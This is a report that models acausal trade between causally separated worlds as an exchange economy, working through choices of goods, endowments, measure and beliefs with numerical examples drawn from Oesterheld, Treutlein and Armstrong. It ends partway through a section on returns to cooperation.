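# Endowments, goods and prices when modeling acausal trade as an exchange economy

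## What acausal trade is, and what an exchange economy assumes

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other does and wants. The idea grew out of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Cosmology describes where such agents might live. If the universe is vast, or is one of many, most of its inhabitants are in regions that no signal from Earth will ever reach. In this report, a world is such a region together with the resources its inhabitants control. Some writers on decision theory hold that agents in different worlds can trade even though they cannot write to each other, ship goods or sign contracts.

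An exchange economy is a model in which traders start with fixed stocks of goods and only swap them. It is the simplest setting in which economists study prices. In both an exchange economy and acausal trade between worlds that never touch, parties with different wants and means could all do better by rearranging who gets what, but they need some way to settle the terms. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposed that all cooperators maximize one weighted sum of their utility functions (a utility function is a numerical score for how much an agent wants each outcome). Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treated the choice of terms as a bargaining problem. A market with prices would be another way to settle them.

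### Cooperating with someone out of reach

Suppose two agents sit in separate rooms and each chooses once. Each can take $1 for herself or give $3 to the other. If both give, each ends with $3, and if both take, each ends with $1. If one takes and the other gives, the taker ends with $4 and the giver with nothing. Whatever the other agent does, taking pays $1 more than giving, so two agents who look only at what their choices cause will both take, and both will end up worse off than if both had given. This is the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

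Now suppose the two agents are computer programs with identical source code, the case Treutlein starts with. Given the same inputs, they must make the same choice, so they get either $3 each or $1 each. Neither program's choice causes the other's, but each is excellent evidence about the other. Under evidential decision theory, an agent picks the act with the best expected outcome given that she performs it, so she gives. She also gives under functional decision theory, in which she chooses as though settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it runs. Douglas Hofstadter called cooperation on these grounds superrationality in 1983. On the standard reading of causal decision theory, she still takes. Philosophers have not settled the dispute, and even *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a forum FAQ by supporters of the idea, grants that causal decision theory has a good deal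 of academic support. Someone who fully accepts causal decision theory has little reason to trade acausally on any terms.

The agents need not be perfect copies. Let p be the probability that the other agent gives if she gives, and q the probability that the other gives if she takes. Giving is then worth 3p dollars to her and taking is worth 1 + 3q, so giving is better whenever p − q exceeds 1/3. With more partners, a smaller difference can be enough. In Oesterheld's version of a game by Hofstadter, twenty people receive the same letter, and each can either cooperate, which adds $2 to the account of every other participant, or defect, which adds $5 to her own. Each participant gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. If her choice shifts the probability of cooperation equally for all nineteen others, cooperating is better for her once the shift exceeds 5/38, or about 13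 percentage points.

So far both players want money in their own accounts. Trade becomes more interesting when values and circumstances differ. Oesterheld describes an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and whose world has little suffering left. With her next effort she can produce either 1 unit of value by her own standards or 100 units for agents elsewhere who care about happy lives, art and science. An agent in another world values art and interesting things. Her world already has plenty of both, but also a great deal of suffering that she could easily relieve. By giving up little, each can provide what the other can hardly achieve in her own world. If they reason alike, each one's decision to help gives her evidence that the other helps too.

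Nothing moves between the two worlds. In return for what she gives up, the suffering reducer gets less suffering in a place she will never see, and she gains from this only because she cares about that place. Someone who cares only about her own comfort or the good of her neighbours gains nothing from a distant partner, so trade gives her no reason to give anything up. Concern for other worlds is one of five conditions that Oesterheld sets for a cooperator. She must also care about how the world goes, and not only about her own acts or states of mind; others must be able to learn her values in enough detail; they must have the power to serve those values; and the whole arrangement must leave everyone better off. Requiring concern for other worlds is a real restriction. Oesterheld observes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give rather little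 to charity, and mostly to local causes. An agent with partly local values can still trade, but only her concern for other worlds gives her a reason to.

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the variant in which agents cooperate because they make decisions similarly, without simulating each other. In trade based on prediction, each agent models the other, perhaps by reading its source code, and adopts a policy such as cooperating exactly when the other does. This creates a loop, because each has to finish predicting the other before it can decide. Oesterheld notes that programs can sometimes escape the loop. He regards superrationality as the special case in which similarity makes the modelling unnecessary, so humans might manage it, while trade by mutual modelling requires superintelligent machines. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* also distinguishes the two. Treutlein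 finds no principled distinction, because an agent who wants to know what a similar but not identical reasoner would do, given her own choice, must already think about how that reasoner is thinking about her. Treutlein's view seems better for setting the terms of trade, since neither mechanism determines how much each side should give.

Similarity could also link agents most strongly where they have the least to gain from trade. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making in which agents correlate much more strongly with those who share their values than with those who do not. Agents who want the same things have little to gain from trading with each other.

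### The exchange economy from scratch

Take a number of traders and a number of goods. Trader i begins with an endowment e_i, a list of how much of each good she owns, and has preferences over bundles, which a utility function u_i represents. Nobody produces anything. A price list p attaches a number to each good, and the cost of a bundle x_i is the sum of price times quantity over all the goods, written p·x_i. The trader can afford any bundle that costs no more than her endowment would fetch:

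p·x_i ≤ p·e_i

This is her budget constraint. Prices enter it twice, as the University of Helsinki's *Microeconomic theory Lecture 6* stresses, because they determine both what consumption costs and what the endowment is worth. A trader who owns ten apples and no pears can buy at most four pears when an apple costs 2 and a pear costs 5. If the price of an apple rises to 3, she can buy six pears with the same ten apples. Doubling every price doesn't change what she can buy, so only relative prices matter.

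Each trader then picks the bundle she likes best among those she can afford. She is a price-taker, meaning she chooses as if her own choice could not change the prices. At most prices, traders want more apples in total than exist, or fewer. The market clears when the total demand for every good equals the total stock. A Walrasian equilibrium, named after the economist Léon Walras, consists of prices and an allocation at which every price-taking trader gets her best affordable bundle and the market clears. HET Website's *Indeterminacy of Contract* describes Walras's account of how a market might reach equilibrium. Someone proposes prices, and the traders, who deal only with the market and never with one another, report what they would buy and sell. If the reports do not balance, the proposer cancels everything and tries other prices.

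*Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (Arrow and Debreu, 1954) proves that such an equilibrium exists under fairly general assumptions, in a model with production as well as exchange. Some economies have several equilibria.

Economists judge the result by whether it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no change could improve it for one trader without making another worse off. The first welfare theorem is that every Walrasian equilibrium is Pareto optimal. To prove it, suppose some other allocation of the same goods were better for one trader and worse for none. The trader who gains could not have afforded her new bundle, or she would have bought it. Every other trader's new bundle must cost at least as much as her endowment is worth, or she could have bought it and spent the rest on something better. The new bundles would then cost more in total than the endowments, which is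 impossible because they contain the same goods at the same prices. The proof assumes that each trader cares only about her own bundle and always wants a little more of something. The first assumption is a problem when two value systems want the same thing to exist in the same world.

By the second welfare theorem, if traders tend to prefer mixtures to extremes, any Pareto optimal allocation can be an equilibrium once someone suitably redistributes the endowments. A modeler can therefore treat efficiency and fairness separately, because trade at equilibrium prices is efficient and the starting endowments determine who ends up rich. No government can redistribute anything between worlds, so she has to build any view about fair division into her assumptions about who owns what.

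The core is the set of outcomes that no group of traders can improve on for all its members by acting alone, which is a stricter requirement than Pareto optimality. HET Website illustrates it with three people, Robinson, Friday and Quixote. Robinson proposes a three-way deal that Friday and Quixote would each accept individually, but the two would do better by trading with each other and leaving him out, so the proposal is not in the core. Every core outcome is Pareto optimal, since otherwise the group of all traders could improve on it. The same requirement can be applied to acausal trade, where a subset of cooperators might plausibly pursue their own compromise if it served them better, as Treutlein points out.

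### Why a modeler would want prices

In an example from Treutlein, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. They live in separate worlds, but each cares about what happens in both. Alice's utility is the total number of units the two of them spend on her cause. Bob's cause has diminishing returns within each world. Spending s units on it in one world gives him a utility of √(2s), and his utilities from the two worlds add up (additive separability). If each spends everything on their own cause, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, about 3.16.

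They can both do better. The first unit spent on Bob's cause in another world is worth more to him than the fifth at home, so an efficient plan spends the same amount s on his cause in each world. Alice then gets 15 − 2s and Bob gets 2√(2s). Neither is worse off than without trade if s is between 1.25 and 2.5. At s = 1.25, Alice gets 12.5 and Bob gains nothing from the trade. At s = 2.5, Alice is back at 10 and Bob gets about 4.47. Every s strictly between these values is Pareto optimal and benefits both, so requiring efficiency and mutual gain does not determine which one they should choose.

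Francis Edgeworth argued in 1881 that two isolated traders bartering with each other have a range of efficient bargains open to them, and that theory cannot predict which they will strike. He thought haggling was more fundamental than Walras's announced prices. But agents in separate worlds can't haggle, because they can't exchange offers or refusals. Suppose Alice plans on the terms best for her and spends 1.25 units on Bob's cause, while Bob plans on the terms best for him and spends 2.5 units on Alice's. Alice ends with 11.25 instead of the 12.5 she expected, and Bob with about 3.82 instead of 4.47. Both still gain here, but neither gets the deal that made cooperation look attractive. If each had planned to give even less, the gains would have shrunk towards zero.

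Treutlein acknowledges that nobody bargains in ECL but still defends a bargaining model, partly because cooperators have to settle on some compromise and partly because a well-motivated solution could be a Schelling point, an outcome that people pick without communicating because it stands out. Treutlein proposes the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the traders' gains. A market model can be defended in the same way, because anyone who knows the traders' wants and endowments can compute the equilibrium prices alone. If there is one equilibrium, everyone who computes it correctly will agree on the terms. If there are a few, they will at least have narrowed a continuum of possible terms to a short list.

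Prices select among efficient splits only in combination with ownership. The forum essay *What's A "Market"?* uses "prices" in a weaker sense, to mean the rates at which everyone trades off one goal against another at a Pareto optimum, whether or not anyone exchanged anything. Alice and Bob have such a rate at every efficient split. In both worlds, moving a little of the resource from her cause to his gains him about 0.63 for each unit she loses at the lower end of the range, and about 0.45 at the upper end. Because each split has its own rate, the rates alone can't determine which split is chosen. The budget constraint makes the selection possible by limiting each trader to bundles she could buy with what she owned at the start.

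In a textbook exchange economy, most of the modeling assumptions are already given. For trade between worlds, the modeler has to supply them herself, and the order matters. She first has to say what is traded, since nothing can be shipped. Then she has to decide who owns it, including whether a trader's wealth depends on how common her kind is across the worlds. Once she has defined the goods and endowments, she can ask which prices clear the market. Next, she has to explain why anyone would keep their side of a trade when no partner will ever observe a default. Treutlein uses the dependency equilibrium for this, a joint belief about everyone's actions in which each agent's action is best given what it indicates about the others. Finally, she has to explain why traders would take prices as given when there may be only two of them, or when one trader's choice is evidence about the choices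 of everyone like her.

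## Choosing the goods when nothing can be shipped

Every model of an exchange economy starts with a list of goods. In a village market, goods are things one person can hand to another. Agents in separate worlds cannot hand each other anything, so the modeler must choose goods that one trader can supply or withhold and that a distant trader can want. These goods must also come in countable amounts so that they can have a price per unit.

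### Four candidates

Existing objects are all that traders swap in a textbook exchange economy, but they are nearly useless as goods here. Suppose a sculpture already stands in world 2, and an art lover in world 1 is glad that it exists. She has that benefit whatever she does, so she has no reason to offer anything for it, except perhaps to stop someone from destroying it. She can only trade for a sculpture that nobody would otherwise make. Even then, objects are an awkward unit when worlds differ a lot. The forum post *Universes can specialize*, which argues that each universe should make what it is comparatively best at making, discusses hypothetical partners in universes that contain no atoms. An art lover might do best with sculptures in one world and something with no earthly counterpart in another, and the list of goods would have to name every such thing.

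Raw resources, such as energy or labour, are easier to count. But if Alice "gives" Bob a ton of steel in her own world and keeps using it for her own cause, Bob has received nothing. The steel is worth something to him only if it comes with a promise about what she will do with it.

A third possibility is to trade in utility itself, since utility measures what the traders ultimately want. Treutlein comes close to this by representing a player's options by the amounts of utility she can produce for everyone, which suits a bargaining model. The arbitrary scale of utility matters little. Multiplying someone's utility function by ten leaves her preferences unchanged, and in a market it would only cut the price per unit to a tenth, as a switch from kilograms to hectograms would. However, a unit of resource may yield less utility the more someone has already spent on the same cause, so nobody can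 say how many units of utility a world could supply without knowing how the other resources will be used. Selling utility by the unit also changes who gains from trade, as a later calculation shows.

The best candidate is the use of one unit of resource in world j for value system k. A value system is a set of preferences, held by one or many agents, that can be served in any world. Treutlein's example of Alice and Bob already counts in these units, since each of them divides a stock of resource between two causes. Let x_jk be the number of units in world j that go to value system k. If world j has R_j units altogether, then

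x_j1 + x_j2 + … + x_jK ≤ R_j

The resource's owner can count these uses and could have kept them for herself. Each use takes place in the world that supplies it, so nobody needs to ship anything.

### Place, event and beneficiary

This definition has precedents in economics. Debreu and Arrow treated the same good at two locations or two dates as two different commodities. In *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, Debreu (1975) gave the fuller definition that had become standard by then, in which a commodity is a good or service with specified physical characteristics, to be delivered at a specified date and location if a specified event occurs. The condition about events comes from a 1953 paper by Arrow. Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, gives the example of an apple in New York, which is a different commodity depending on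 how hard it is snowing in Paris. The theorems of price theory apply to any list of goods for which the assumptions about preferences and production hold, so economists could extend them to foreign trade and insurance by relabelling the goods.

When a good is the use of a resource in world j for value system k, the index j is a location, but it can also serve as an event. Safra's *Contingent Commodities* describes a contingent commodity as one whose specification includes the event in which it becomes available. A buyer who doubts that world 2 exists can treat its goods this way. Suppose she could make 1 diamond at home and expects 10 from world 2 if it exists. At a 20% chance of its existing, the expected number is 2, which is still more than 1. The analogy is limited because only one of Arrow's events ever happens, whereas many worlds can exist side by side, and a trader can value what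 happens in all of them.

The index k also has a precedent. Geanakoplos recounts that in 1969 Arrow brought public goods and externalities into the theory by introducing an imaginary technology that turns each good into many copies, each labelled with a different consumer's name. The index k labels each use by the value system it serves, much as Arrow labelled each copy by consumer.

Dates are harder to apply, because worlds that cannot signal to each other have no common clock. A modeler can date goods by local time or, more simply, treat each world's whole future as a single period. Treutlein similarly simplifies by modeling cooperation as a one-off decision.

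### How something made elsewhere can benefit someone here

A commenter on *Universes can specialize* objected that division of labour depends on moving goods from where people make them to where people want them, and asked how anyone here could gain from goods that will never arrive. The author replied that the argument does depend on people caring about goods in other universes, and expected many people to care.

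Oesterheld's condition that a cooperator care about other worlds is compatible with price theory, because a trader can pay for something without possessing it. For example, someone who donates to protect a reef she will never visit gets what she paid for if the reef survives.

In *Ethical Consumerism*, Trammell studies a general equilibrium in which individuals care about the total quantity supplied of each good as well as their own consumption, as someone concerned for animal welfare might. Trammell finds only narrow conditions that guarantee such an equilibrium, and shows that a consumer may buy less of every good whose total supply she wants to increase. So a market model can include concern for what exists elsewhere, but it may lose some of its standard properties.

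The forum post *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds* discusses giving weight to other actors' "universe-wide values". Only such values belong on the exchange model's list of value systems that distant traders might trade to have promoted.

### The rivalry test

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's. Bread is rival, unlike the beam of a lighthouse. The resource in world 1 is rival, since a unit that goes into widgets cannot also go into diamonds. The goods made from it may be non-rival, because distant traders benefit from the goods' existence, and any number of traders can benefit at once.

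For each use, the modeler should ask how many value systems care about it. If only one does, the use behaves as a private good, because its buyer receives the whole benefit. Making widgets qualifies if only widget lovers care about widgets. Relieving suffering doesn't qualify if one value system wants less suffering and another wants happy lives, since both would gain from the same act. Nor does a use that another value system dislikes.

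The distinction affects how much the worlds should produce. Geanakoplos explains that in an efficient plan, the cost of one more unit of a private good equals its value to each consumer who buys it, while the cost of one more unit of a public good equals the sum of its values to everyone who benefits. A market that charged one buyer for a use that three value systems want would therefore tend to supply too little of it, so goods wanted by several value systems need a separate pricing rule.

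The test has to count value systems, not agents. Suppose a thousand agents in different worlds hold the same values. Each benefits from every use of resources that serves those values, so if the modeler enters them as separate traders, all the goods they want become public goods among them, and each might leave the others to provide them. The modeler can avoid this problem by entering the value system as one trader with the combined endowments of its adherents. This assumes that the adherents act together, which is easiest to defend for agents of one type, who share values, circumstances and a decision procedure and so choose alike.

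This test only separates the uses that an exchange model can handle with ordinary prices from those it cannot. It does not define public goods in general. Arrow (1969), in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, complained that the literature contained no clear general definition of them.

### Production and comparative advantage between worlds

Most acausal trade involves production as well as exchange, because a distant trader gives something in return only for what would not otherwise exist. Traders in World 1 turn its resources into widgets because someone elsewhere wants them. Debreu and Arrow's model includes production units alongside consumers. Each unit has a set of feasible plans that list outputs as positive numbers and inputs as negative ones.

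Suppose one unit of resource makes 10 widgets or 1 diamond in world 1, and 1 widget or 10 diamonds in world 2. Each world has one owner, who has one unit of the resource. Owner 1 wants only diamonds, owner 2 wants only widgets, and each values them equally in either world. If each owner produces what they want themselves, owner 1 makes 1 diamond and owner 2 makes 1 widget. If each instead produces what the other wants, owner 1 makes 10 widgets and owner 2 makes 10 diamonds. Each owner then gets ten times as much of the good they want, without anything being shipped.

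If the owners swap tastes, the gain disappears, because trade requires each owner to want what the other's world makes comparatively well. Owner 1 now wants widgets and makes 10 of them alone, and owner 2 makes 10 diamonds. Suppose owner 1 diverts a hundredth of her resource to diamonds. She loses 0.1 widgets and owner 2 gains 0.01 diamonds. To replace those widgets, owner 2 would have to use a tenth of her own resource and make 1 fewer diamond. No trade benefits both owners, even though their worlds are as different as before.

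The same reasoning gives a general test for two owners. Let y_jk be the amount that one extra unit of resource in world j produces of what value system k wants, and let owner 1 hold value system 1 and owner 2 hold value system 2. If owner 1 diverts a small amount ε to owner 2's cause, she loses y_11·ε and owner 2 gains y_12·ε. Owner 2 can make good the loss by spending y_11·ε/y_21 on owner 1's cause, which costs her y_22·y_11·ε/y_21. She still comes out ahead if

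y_12 · y_21 > y_11 · y_22

In the first economy the two sides are 100 and 1, and after the swap of tastes they are 1 and 100. Each side of the inequality contains one quantity measured in each value system's units, so rescaling either system's units doesn't change the result, and the modeler doesn't need to know how many widgets are as good as a diamond.

Both owners can gain even if one world is better at making everything. Suppose the owners have their original tastes, but a unit of resource in world 2 makes only half a widget or half a diamond, so world 2 is worse at both. Alone, owner 1 gets 1 diamond and owner 2 gets half a widget. Making a diamond means giving up 10 widgets in world 1 but only 1 widget in world 2, so world 2 has a comparative advantage in diamonds. If world 2 makes only diamonds and world 1 puts 0.6 of its resource into diamonds and 0.4 into widgets, owner 1 gets 1.1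 diamonds and owner 2 gets 4 widgets. World 1 does not specialize completely in widgets, because owner 1 would then get only the half diamond from world 2, which is less than owner 1 gets alone. The forum post *Framing Practicum* points out that comparative advantage also applies to parts of a system that have no wants of their own and serve a common set of goals.

When doubling the input doubles the output, as it does in these examples, the modeler can turn the production economy back into an exchange economy. Producers with such a technology earn no profit in equilibrium, so nobody's income depends on them, and the modeler can drop them and write the yields into the buyers' preferences. In the first example, owner 1's utility becomes x_11 + 10x_21, because she gets one diamond for each unit of resource that serves her in world 1 and ten for each unit in world 2. If every use also passes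 the rivalry test, each world has only one good, which is its resource together with the right to direct its use. Traders then swap control over resources in one world for control over resources in another.

*Universes can specialize* applies the idea to the whole future. It imagines someone who lives in a universe badly suited to making widgets and has linear values, so that twice as many widgets are always twice as good. Advanced civilizations would simulate other universes to learn what their inhabitants value, then fill their own universe with whatever it can best contribute. The author concludes that if they get acausal trade right, our universe will mostly contain what it is comparatively best at making, whether or not anyone here wants it. The author considers specialization the most important source of gains, ahead of making goods that suit several value systems at once. However,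 the author also suspects that a shared objective might describe such cooperation better than a market.

The post quotes brief, offhand reactions from researchers. DiGiovanni had the impression that people working on acausal trade already knew the thesis and agreed with it, at least as a baseline policy that other economic considerations might modify. Emery Cooper thought it plausible that universes with different laws of physics should specialize a great deal, but expected goods that suit several value systems to be important too. The post doesn't estimate how much productivity varies between universes, which determines the size of the gain. If the worlds in the first example made 1.1 of one good or 1 of the other, rather than 10 or 1, each owner would gain 10% from specializing instead of 900%.

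### Additive separability and two kinds of diminishing returns

Owner 1's utility in the widget economy is a sum with one term for each world. Additive separability is the property that a trader's total utility is the sum of separate contributions from each world. In Treutlein's notation, if a_j is what player j does in her own world, player i's utility is

u_i(a) = u_i,1(a_1) + u_i,2(a_2) + … + u_i,n(a_n)

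If an agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each world, what happens in world 1 adds the same amount to her utility whatever happens in world 2. Treutlein assumes this for many results because it makes the analysis much easier. The modeler can take the set of contributions each world can make to everyone's utility and add these sets together. The assumption rules out value systems with diminishing returns across the whole multiverse and those based on average happiness.

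It allows diminishing returns within each world. Suppose a trader's utility from two worlds is √s_1 + √s_2, where s_1 and s_2 are the units of resource that serve her in each. Four units in a single world give her a utility of 2, while two units in each give her about 2.83. Uses in different worlds are therefore distinct goods to her, and she will buy some of each even if one costs more. Trade can then be worthwhile even between equally productive worlds, as it was for Alice and Bob. The test above still applies, with each y measured at the allocation the traders would choose without trade.

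Now suppose her utility is √(s_1 + s_2). Her returns diminish with the total across all worlds, so four units give her a utility of 2 wherever they are. An extra unit in world 1 is worth less to her the more there is in world 2, so additive separability fails. An exchange economy can still model her, because only the ranking of bundles matters in a market without uncertainty. She ranks bundles by their total number of units, as does someone whose utility is s_1 + s_2, so at any list of prices both would buy wherever a unit is cheapest. The square root does matter in Treutlein's bargaining model, since the Nash solution multiplies the sizes of the traders' gains, and it matters if she faces risk.

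Diminishing returns across worlds do affect her purchases if she has two causes, such as wildlife and libraries. The more libraries exist in any of the worlds, the more she prefers to buy wildlife instead. The modeler then has to list the two uses separately and estimate how much of each exists across all the worlds. This requires a lot of information, but the market model can accommodate it.

When returns diminish within a world, it also matters whether the traders sell uses or utility. Suppose that producing x units of utility for Bob in Alice's world takes x²/2 units of resource, and that a unit of resource costs 1. If Bob wants 2 units of utility there, this takes 2 units of resource. He pays 2 if Alice sells uses. If she sells utility, the competitive price per unit is the cost of the last one, which is 2, so he pays 4 for the same outcome. Debreu and Arrow note that economists usually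 explain a firm's diminishing returns by some factor that the firm owns and cannot sell separately. Here that factor would be the remaining room for Bob's cause in Alice's world, and selling utility makes him pay her for it. If returns diminish because the easy opportunities in her world run out, she might claim to own those opportunities. If they diminish only because Bob cares less about a second unit in the same place, her claim is much weaker. When the traders sell uses, Bob keeps the surplus unless the modeler lists the opportunities as something Alice owns.

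Some preferences concern particular places. *Universes can specialize* mentions people who might want one small structure in each of many universes, and others who might want a whole small universe for a single purpose. It speculates that universes too small or ill-suited for mass production might mostly serve such wishes. If someone wants one structure per universe, a second structure in the same universe adds nothing, but the value still adds up across universes and the model can treat the structures as ordinary goods. For someone who wants an entire universe, half of it may be worth nothing. Her preferences would then violate the assumption that traders like mixtures at least as well as extremes, which standard proofs of equilibrium use, so the modeler may have to treat the universe as one indivisible good. Cooper expects "porous and situational values" to be significant in how much value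 is at stake, but not in the resources they use. If "situational" means tied to particular places or circumstances, the model may need many small goods of this kind.

If some value systems care about diversity, the modeler needs a longer list of goods, because the list has to specify what kind of thing each use of resources produces. Cooper suggests that some value systems will care about variety within a universe, and that satisfying them might take fairly few resources. This preference can still be additively separable, since each world's mixture can contribute its own term. Someone who wants variety across all worlds is harder to include. If only the first example of each kind counts, the value of a new kind of flower in world 1 depends on whether it already grows in world 2. She also benefits when other value systems use their resources to make things unlike what already exists, so those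 things fail the rivalry test.

Average utilitarians, who want to maximize everyone's average welfare, are harder to model. Suppose world 1 has ten people with welfare 5 and world 2 has ten people with welfare 9, so the overall average is 7. Adding a person with welfare 6 to world 1 raises that world's average from 5 to about 5.09 but lowers the overall average to about 6.95. Whether average utilitarians consider the new life good or bad therefore depends on the welfare of people in world 2, whom nobody in world 1 can observe. In general, adding a person with welfare w to N people whose average is A changes the average by (w − A)/(N + 1).

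An average utilitarian therefore cares about every life that anyone creates for any purpose. Lives above the average benefit her even if she gives nothing in return, and lives below it harm her. She might want to offer others something not to create such lives, so the list of goods would have to include rights to create them. Arrow proposed markets for side effects of this kind. Murty (2006), in *Externalities and Fundamental Nonconvexities*, recounts David Starrett's 1972 finding that when one firm's production harms another's, adding rights to cause that harm to the list can make the firms' sets of feasible plans nonconvex, meaning that a mixture of two feasible plans may not be feasible. Debreu and Arrow's proof that an equilibrium exists assumes that these sets are convex, so completing the list of goods can undermine the proof. Starrett's result is about firms and doesn't automatically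 extend to average utilitarians in other worlds.

When there are very many people, one world's decisions hardly affect average welfare A, so an average utilitarian ranks those decisions almost as if each new person, with welfare w, added w − A to a sum. That sum is additively separable, and a modeler can use it as an approximation. The approximation fails if trade changes what a large share of all worlds do, so the modeler should recompute A from the final allocation and check that it is still close to the value she assumed.

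## Deciding what each trader owns

In an exchange economy, a trader's endowment determines both her purchasing power, because she can spend what her goods would sell for, and what she keeps if she refuses to trade. In a village market, the ten apples a trader could sell are the same ten she could take home. In trade between worlds, what she can spend and what she keeps can differ. She may own much that no distant partner has reason to count on, and how well she does after refusing depends partly on what other people do in places she cares about.

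Before listing something as an endowment, a modeler can therefore ask whether having more of it lets the owner buy more, and whether the owner would still have it after refusing every trade.

### Resources, control and measure

The resources in a trader's own world are both what she can offer in trade and what she keeps if she refuses to trade. Alice can spend any of her 10 units on Bob's cause, or she can refuse to trade and spend all 10 on her own. Her wealth is the number of units she owns times the price of a unit, so owning many units doesn't necessarily make her rich. A civilization with a million units of something useful only for its own purposes can do well without trade, but it can't buy anything because no other trader wants those units.

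The forum wiki's entry *Acausal trade* requires the two sides to be close enough in power for the weaker to do something worthwhile for the stronger. The exchange model has no such threshold, so someone with a thousandth of Alice's resources can sell a thousandth as much at the same prices. The wiki's condition makes sense if each trade uses a fixed amount of resources, such as the computing needed to work out what a partner wants, because a very poor partner could never offer enough to make up for it.

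Many worlds will have more than one owner. If Alice controls 30% of a world with 10 units and can use her part as she likes, her endowment is 3 units. If instead a hundred people decide by majority vote how to use all 10 units, the modeler should enter the whole electorate as one trader. Each person has a hundredth of the votes, but can't direct a tenth of a unit to a distant cause, or keep a tenth of a unit back if the majority decides to trade. Even a share that Alice can use freely may not be secure, because other people in the same world could take it by force.

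Measure, the weight given to a world or an agent when many exist, multiplies whatever each agent owns. If a type makes up 20% of all agents and each member controls 5 units, the type owns as much as another that makes up 80% with 1.25 units each. Members of a type choose alike, so when one refuses to trade they all do, and the type keeps the whole amount. Measure therefore affects both what a type has to trade and what it keeps if it refuses, but only for the type as a whole. This makes a common type a very large trader.

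An example from Treutlein shows both effects. Two types have equally rich members and diminishing returns, and the Nash bargaining solution sets the terms of trade. When the types are equally common, each gets 0.5 without trade and about 0.71 with it. When type 1 makes up three quarters of all agents, it gets 0.75 without trade and about 0.92 with it, while type 2 gets 0.25 and about 0.39. The rarer type offers less and gets less without trade, but it gains proportionally more from trading, about 56% compared with 23%. In a market, measure can even equal purchasing power, as a later calculation shows.

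The probability that buyers assign to a trader's existence belongs in their preferences rather than in her endowment, like a buyer's doubt about whether world 2 exists. If they think there is a 10% chance that she exists, her help is worth a tenth as much to them as it would be if they were certain, but she knows that she exists and can still use everything she owns.

### Beliefs as an exchange rate

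Treutlein builds such doubts into the utility function. There are n players, each in her own world, and p(t'|t) is the probability that an agent of type t assigns to any given other player having type t'. (This p is a belief, not a price.) If α_t' is what every agent of type t' does, then type t's expected utility is

EU_t(α) = u_t,t(α_t) + (n − 1) · Σ_t' p(t'|t) · u_t',t(α_t')

Here u_t',t is the utility that one agent of type t' produces for type t. The first term is what an agent produces for herself, and the sum covers the other n − 1 players, including those of her own type. With 101 players, if an agent thinks each of the others has a 30% chance of being type 2, and every type 2 agent gives her 2 units, she expects 100 × 0.3 × 2 = 60 units from type 2 agents, while her own world might supply one or two. Treutlein drops the first term when n is large. This isn't safe if there are about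 as many types as players, because each type then has only a few expected members however large n is.

An agent's own type appears in the sum because agents of the same type choose alike. If she gives something up, so do they, and she cares about their losses too. A compromise benefits type t if what the other types add, weighted by p(t'|t), exceeds what type t gives up, weighted by p(t|t). The ratio of the two beliefs is an exchange rate. Suppose an agent of type 1 thinks each other player has a 3/4 chance of being type 1 and a 1/4 chance of being type 2. One unit from every type 2 agent is worth a third as much to her as one unit from every type 1 agent, so she gains only if each type 2 agent gives more than 3 units for each unit a type 1 agent gives up.

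If type 2 believes the same about its own kind, both sides demand this rate, and trade has to be very productive to satisfy them. The earlier test for gains from trade compared y_12 · y_21 with y_11 · y_22, where y_jk is what a unit of resource in world j produces for value system k. If types 1 and 2 now take the place of the two owners, Treutlein's formula turns the test into

p(1|2) · y_12 · p(2|1) · y_21 > p(1|1) · y_11 · p(2|2) · y_22

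With beliefs of 3/4 and 1/4, a trade can benefit both types only if the left side of the original test is more than nine times the right side. The widget and diamond economy passes, since its two sides were 100 and 1. If each world could make either 1.1 units of what the other type wants or 1 unit of what its own type wants, the two sides would be 1.21 and 1, so no trade would benefit both types.

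If both types hold the same beliefs about everyone else, the probabilities cancel and the original test applies again, even when one type is rare. Rarity makes a type poor, but trade becomes harder when each type thinks its own kind is more common than its partner thinks it is.

Treutlein observes that the same probability can also include uncertainty about whether the other players are similar enough to cooperate. A partner who has a 50% chance of existing, and a 20% chance of reasoning the right way if she exists, is worth as much as one who is certain to cooperate but can give only a tenth as much.

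### Partners who may not exist

*Acausal trade*, the first in a series of posts by Stuart Armstrong, describes agents in separate rooms who will never meet and aren't sure the others exist. Armstrong then considers two such agents in symmetric positions. An agent who produces x units of utility for the other loses x²/2 of her own, so each further unit takes more from her than the last. If both certainly exist, each should give 1 unit. Each then loses 0.5 and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5.

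Now suppose that each knows she exists but gives the other only a probability q of existing. If both plan to give x, each expects to receive qx and pays x²/2. The marginal cost of giving is x and the marginal return is q, so they should stop at x = q. Each then gains

q · q − q²/2 = q²/2

This comes to 0.5 when q is 1, 0.125 when q is 0.5, and 0.005 when q is 0.1. Armstrong calls this effect the "double decrease". At q = 0.5, the partner is there half as often and gives half as much when she is. If both had still given 1 unit, as in the original terms, each would have expected to gain 0.5 from the partner and lose 0.5 by giving, so trade would have been pointless.

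Losing partners who certainly exist does less damage. If each agent has n such partners, and helping one doesn't affect her ability to help another, she gains n/2, so halving the number of partners halves her gain. The loss is more than proportional only if some actions help several partners at once.

The same fraction also reduces the gains from trade less as a measure than as a probability. Suppose both agents' types certainly exist, but each inhabits only a tenth of all worlds. Averaged over all worlds, type 1 receives 0.1x and loses 0.1 · x²/2. It does best with x = 1 and gains 0.05, ten times as much as when q was a probability of 0.1, because the measure reduces what type 1 loses as well as what it receives. A modeler with a number for a trader's rarity must therefore know whether it is a measure or a probability before computing the gains from trade.

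The double decrease also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein reproduces it in a model with square-root returns, and compares this with logarithmic returns, where every doubling of the resources spent on a cause adds the same amount of utility. The logarithmic case follows Eric Drexler's idea of a "Paretotopia", in which getting a deal at all matters far more than getting a larger share. Both types have equal prior weight, and r is the amount of resources each agent has. Treutlein's formulas give these gains, as a percentage of what a type gets without trade:

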